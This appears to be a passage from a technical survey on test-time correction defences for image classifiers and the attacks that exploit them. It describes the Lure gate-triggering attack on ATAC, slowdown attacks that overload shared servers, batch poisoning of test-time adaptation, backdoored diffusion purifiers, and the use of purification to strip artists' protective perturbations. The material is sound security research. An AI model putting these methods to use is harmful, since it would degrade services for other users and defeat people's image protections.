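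Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the audited company choose the sample, to require large samples, and to combine several statistical tests. Auditors should also have access to the full data, because otherwise they have nothing to compare the sample with.

For images, the evaluator should keep the original files or their cryptographic hashes, which reveal any later change. Recovering the originals from altered images is unreliable. Moon and colleagues tried to reverse their own alterations with full knowledge of the method, and the reconstruction was much worse when the alteration had started from a random point. Adding noise is also an unreliable check, since it failed to undo PGD perturbations in tests by Wu and colleagues.

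A more reliable check is to test the model on new images, collected after the supplier hands over the final model and never accessible to the supplier. The sample need not be large. If a supplier reports 96.92% accuracy for the adversarially trained classifier above, a buyer who tests 200 new images should expect about six errors. The classifier's true accuracy of 84.08% would produce about 32. A reported score of 100% is even easier to check, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 94.38% has only about one chance in 100,000 of getting all 200 right. The new images must resemble those in the original test, since a model whose accuracy was reported honestly can also do worse on harder images.

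## Attacks that exploit the correction step

An attacker can target any part of the correction step, including the rule for deciding when to act, the extra computation and the second network that many methods add. Tests on new images don't measure this risk, because they show only how often a system errs when nobody interferes with it. Researchers have demonstrated some of these attacks on correction steps. They have demonstrated others only on related systems, so applying those to correction steps is an inference.

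### Triggering a correction on purpose

Many corrections have a gate, a test that decides whether an input looks attacked. The gate in ATAC, which corrects CLIP's embeddings, opens when the average agreement τ between the shifts caused by flipping and rotating an image exceeds 0.85. A hard threshold has no usable gradient, so Su and Balogh replaced it with a smooth switch when they computed their adaptive attacks:

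g = 1 / (1 + exp(−40 · (τ − 0.85))).

The attack multiplies the correction by g, which rises from 0.12 at τ = 0.80 to 0.88 at τ = 0.90, so the attacker can use the gradient to find pixel changes that increase g. The Lure attack takes ten steps that raise both τ and the classification loss of the corrected embedding, which triggers the correction and steers it towards a wrong answer. The Avoid attack lowers τ and raises the loss of the uncorrected embedding.

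Lure, which exploits the correction, did more damage on all six datasets than Avoid, which evades it. On the dataset of cat and dog breeds, ATAC's accuracy was 45.8% under Avoid and 10.8% under Lure.

This does not prove that ATAC made CLIP more vulnerable, because ordinary PGD already reduces undefended CLIP's accuracy to almost zero. A direct test would look for perturbed images that CLIP classifies correctly on its own but misclassifies with ATAC. Su and Balogh's experiments suggest that such images would be easy to find. At thresholds of 0.7 or below, ATAC corrected many clean images, and its clean accuracy became extremely low.

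The correction damages clean images so much because it is large. CLIP's embedding has a length of 1, and ATAC moves it by seven times the average shift, so an average shift of length 0.2 produces a correction of length 1.4. An attacker may only need to push τ above 0.85 on a clean image.

### Harm near the decision boundary

A correction without a gate can also help an attacker if it sometimes moves images the wrong way. In the linear example, the attacker has to change each of the 100 input values by 0.05 to lower a score from +0.5 to zero. If the correction lowers some borderline scores by another 0.2, the attacker only has to lower the score to +0.2, which takes a change of 0.03 per value.

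Croce and colleagues found evidence of this effect when they tested the added discriminator, which changes an image until a second network classifies it as clean. Of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the static model withstood AutoAttack on 493, while the corrected system withstood a direct attack on 438. At least 55 images were therefore safe from AutoAttack without the correction but vulnerable with it. On CIFAR-100, the numbers were 233 and 182, a difference of 51 images.

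### Slowing the system down

A gate can also make the running time depend on the input. BaP, which uses a probe implanted in CLIP to detect attacks, takes 3.75 ms on a clean image and 57.37 ms on an attacked one, about 15 times as long. Wang and colleagues measured the longer time on ordinary adversarial images, so an attacker can cause the slowdown without a special method.

The effect on a shared server follows from arithmetic, although there seems to be no published test of it. Suppose a server processes one image at a time and receives Λ images per second. If a clean image takes t_c seconds and a flagged one t_f seconds, the server falls behind once the flagged share exceeds

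φ* = (1/Λ − t_c) / (t_f − t_c).

At 100 images per second, φ* is (10 − 3.75)/(57.37 − 3.75), or about 12%. When all the images are clean, the server is busy only 37.5% of the time. If 12 of every 100 images trigger the correction, the server receives 1.02 seconds of work every second, and the queue grows for all users. The attacker's images only have to raise the probe's response above its threshold, whether or not they fool CLIP. Wang and colleagues' adaptive attack instead tried to keep the response below the threshold.

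A correction with a fixed running time avoids this problem but is slow on every image. In the same tests, R-TPT took about 176 ms on both clean and attacked images. An operator could instead provide enough capacity for BaP to spend 57 ms on every image. This would remove the risk of a slowdown and use about a third of R-TPT's computing time.

Researchers have demonstrated slowdown attacks on many other systems whose running time depends on the input. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, survey this work, including the following attacks:

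| Attack | Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSloth | Classifier that answers easy images on a device and sends the rest to the cloud | Average time on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.5 to about 11 ms |
| DeSparsify | Vision models that skip unimportant parts of an image | 44–100% more computation, with the same predictions |
| AntiNODE | Networks that solve a differential equation in a variable number of steps | Running time 335% higher |
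| From Shield to Target | Safety filters for language models | Up to 148 times the normal delay |

The last two come closest to a correction step. One of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested also solves a differential equation, so AntiNODE's method might work on it if its solver varies the number of steps. The attack on safety filters shows that a component added for protection can become the bottleneck. Making the classifier more robust may not help. *A Panda?* (2020), which introduced DeepSloth, found that adversarial training did not prevent the slowdown, even when the training was adapted in a simple way to these attacks.

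Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) show in *GateDrain* how such an attack can affect other users. They attacked EdgeBoost, in which a small model on the user's device answers when it is confident and sends uncertain images to a larger model in the cloud. The small model takes 1.30 ms and the large one 27.4 ms. With a budget of 8/255, perturbations that narrowed the gap between the two most probable classes raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

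They then simulated a cloud server running close to capacity at 50 requests per second. The 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests became 10.46 times as long, although the attacker sent no extra requests. With other arrival patterns, it became 2.26 to 12.8 times as long. One version of the attack needs no access to the model. It tries up to 30 random patterns on an image and checks only whether the device sends the image to the cloud. Gu and colleagues also put twelve preprocessing defences in front of the gate, but adaptive attacks defeated them.

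The paper's defence limits how many requests each user can send to the cloud, and the small model answers any requests above the limit. An attacker with many accounts can multiply this allowance, so the defence has an optional shared limit for all unverified users. In the paper's tests, the shared limit was 20 requests plus about 15 per second. This limit also turns honest users away from the cloud, so they get less accurate answers.

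An attacker could also exploit a limit on corrections by using up the allowance with flagged images and then sending the image they want misclassified. The system would have to either reject that image or let the attack through by classifying it without a correction.

### Influence through other users' images

If a correction processes several images together, one user's images can affect another user's result. Mao and colleagues' contrastive reversal compares each image with others, which its published code takes from the same batch. An attacker who supplied part of a batch might therefore be able to disrupt the correction of the rest. Croce and colleagues tested this defence by attacking the whole batch, so their results do not show how much one user could harm another.

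Better evidence comes from test-time adaptation, in which a service updates its model with each batch of unlabelled inputs to cope with changes such as a new camera. Suppose a layer subtracts the batch average from a feature. If the victim's image has a value of 0.6 and the average over ten images is 0.5, the result is +0.1. If an attacker controls five of the other images and raises each of their values by 0.4, the average rises to 0.7 and the victim's result becomes −0.1, even though the victim's image is unchanged.

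Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, used this kind of influence to misclassify only images that carry a chosen trigger, such as a small patch. They assumed that the attacker has the original model but does not know the adaptation method or see other users' images. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker divides their own images at random into simulated victims, attack images and bystanders, and adds the trigger to the victims.
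2. They adjust the perturbations on the attack images so that the model gives the victims a chosen label while its predictions for the bystanders change as little as possible.
3. They repeat this with many random divisions, then submit the perturbed images to the service.

About 90% of the images with the trigger received the attacker's label, while the overall pattern of predictions stayed close to normal. An operator without true labels would therefore struggle to notice the attack. The attacker still has to get the trigger into the victim's image, for example by sticking a patch on an object, and the attack images have to be in the same batch.

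Earlier attacks often needed more access. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) criticises the assumption that attackers can read the weights of a constantly changing model. It also notes that a simple confidence threshold can weaken attacks that rely on inputs with very uncertain predictions.

All these attacks target model updates, so they do not show that a correction to the image is equally vulnerable. An operator can avoid the risk by correcting each image separately or comparing it with a fixed set of images.

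### Backdoored purifiers

Seven of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested depend on an additional network. Training a diffusion model can take more than two weeks on eight GPUs, so many operators would prefer to download a trained one. An attacker could publish a purifier with a hidden backdoor, or plant altered images in the data that an operator uses to fine-tune a clean purifier.

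Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, built a backdoored purifier. They first computed a single faint pattern that makes a substitute classifier fail when blended into any image. An ordinary purifier largely neutralises this pattern. They then retrained the purifier to reproduce images with the pattern as faithfully as clean ones, so the pattern survives purification and misleads the classifier.

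The results on CIFAR-10 show why ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor:

| Measurement | Ordinary purifier | Backdoored purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 86.3% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Images with the pattern misclassified | 11.6% | 81.7% |
| Images with the pattern given the attacker's chosen class | 10.4% | 78.4% |

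With the ordinary purifier, the classifier got 10.8% of clean images wrong, so the pattern had almost no effect. The accuracies under PGD and AutoAttack are far higher than in later tests of diffusion purifiers, which suggests these attacks were weak. Their weakness does not affect the last two rows, which measure the backdoor directly.

The backdoor also defeated a system that uses a diffusion model for randomised smoothing. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the system could certify the correct label for only 8.7% of images with the pattern, down from 59.8%. For clean images, the share fell only from 61.4% to 59.8%.

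The attack has two main limits. The attacker has to alter nearly the whole image, since a pattern covering a quarter of it succeeded only about 10% of the time. Success also depends on the classifier. Against a vision transformer, whose design differs greatly from the substitute classifier's, the attack produced the attacker's chosen class only 10.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Using three substitute classifiers instead of one raised this only to 12.7%.

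### Removing protection from images

Sometimes the attacker uses the purifier. Artists and people who publish photographs of themselves can add faint perturbations to their images to stop others from copying their style or face. An image generator fine-tuned on the protected images should then produce distorted results, but purifying the images first removes much of this protection.

In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) propose AntiPure, a protection that targets the purifier instead of the generator. It strengthens fine detail in each small patch of the purifier's output, because purifiers control fine detail less reliably than overall shape. It also makes the purifier less able to adjust its output to the amount of noise in the image.

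They tested it on face photographs by purifying them, fine-tuning the generator Stable Diffusion on the results, and comparing the generated faces with the real person. Anti-DreamBooth is an earlier protection that targets the generator's fine-tuning:

| Protection | Purification steps | Similarity to the real person | Image quality score (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.694 | 15.9 |
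| Anti-DreamBooth | 10 | 0.602 | 32.7 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 40 | 0.639 | 30.3 |
| AntiPure | 10 | 0.636 | 40.3 |
| AntiPure | 40 | 0.599 | 47.5 |

More purification weakened Anti-DreamBooth but made AntiPure more effective. But the similarity scores stayed at about 0.6 in every case, so neither protection stopped the generator from learning the face. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and aim instead for visible flaws that help people recognise a fake. The unprotected photographs in the first row did not go through the purifier, so part of the difference may come from purification.

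AntiPure does not guarantee that an image stays protected. It assumes full access to the purifier, and Yang and colleagues leave better transfer to unknown purifiers for future work. An imitator can choose the purifier and the number of purification steps after seeing the protected image, then keep whichever result looks best. The person who published the image cannot strengthen the protection on copies that others have already downloaded.

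### Trusting a correction too much

A correction can also do harm if an operator trusts its reported accuracy and gives up a better defence. Croce and colleagues tested the added discriminator on SVHN. Under attacks transferred from the static model, the correction appeared to raise robust accuracy from 10.5% to 62.0%, but the figure was only 29.1% when they attacked the complete system. Standard adversarial training is the stronger defence on this task, where it can exceed 40% robust accuracy with a clean accuracy of 86%.

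Transfer tests can even make a harmful correction look useful. On CIFAR-100, the same discriminator seemed to raise robust accuracy from 23.3% to 32.3%, but under direct attack it lowered accuracy to 18.2%.

Su and Balogh's tests of CLIP carry a similar risk. They first compared ATAC with adversarial fine-tuning under ordinary PGD and concluded that test-time correction was better. An operator who read only that comparison might have dropped adversarial fine-tuning for a robustness advantage that largely disappears under the Lure attack.
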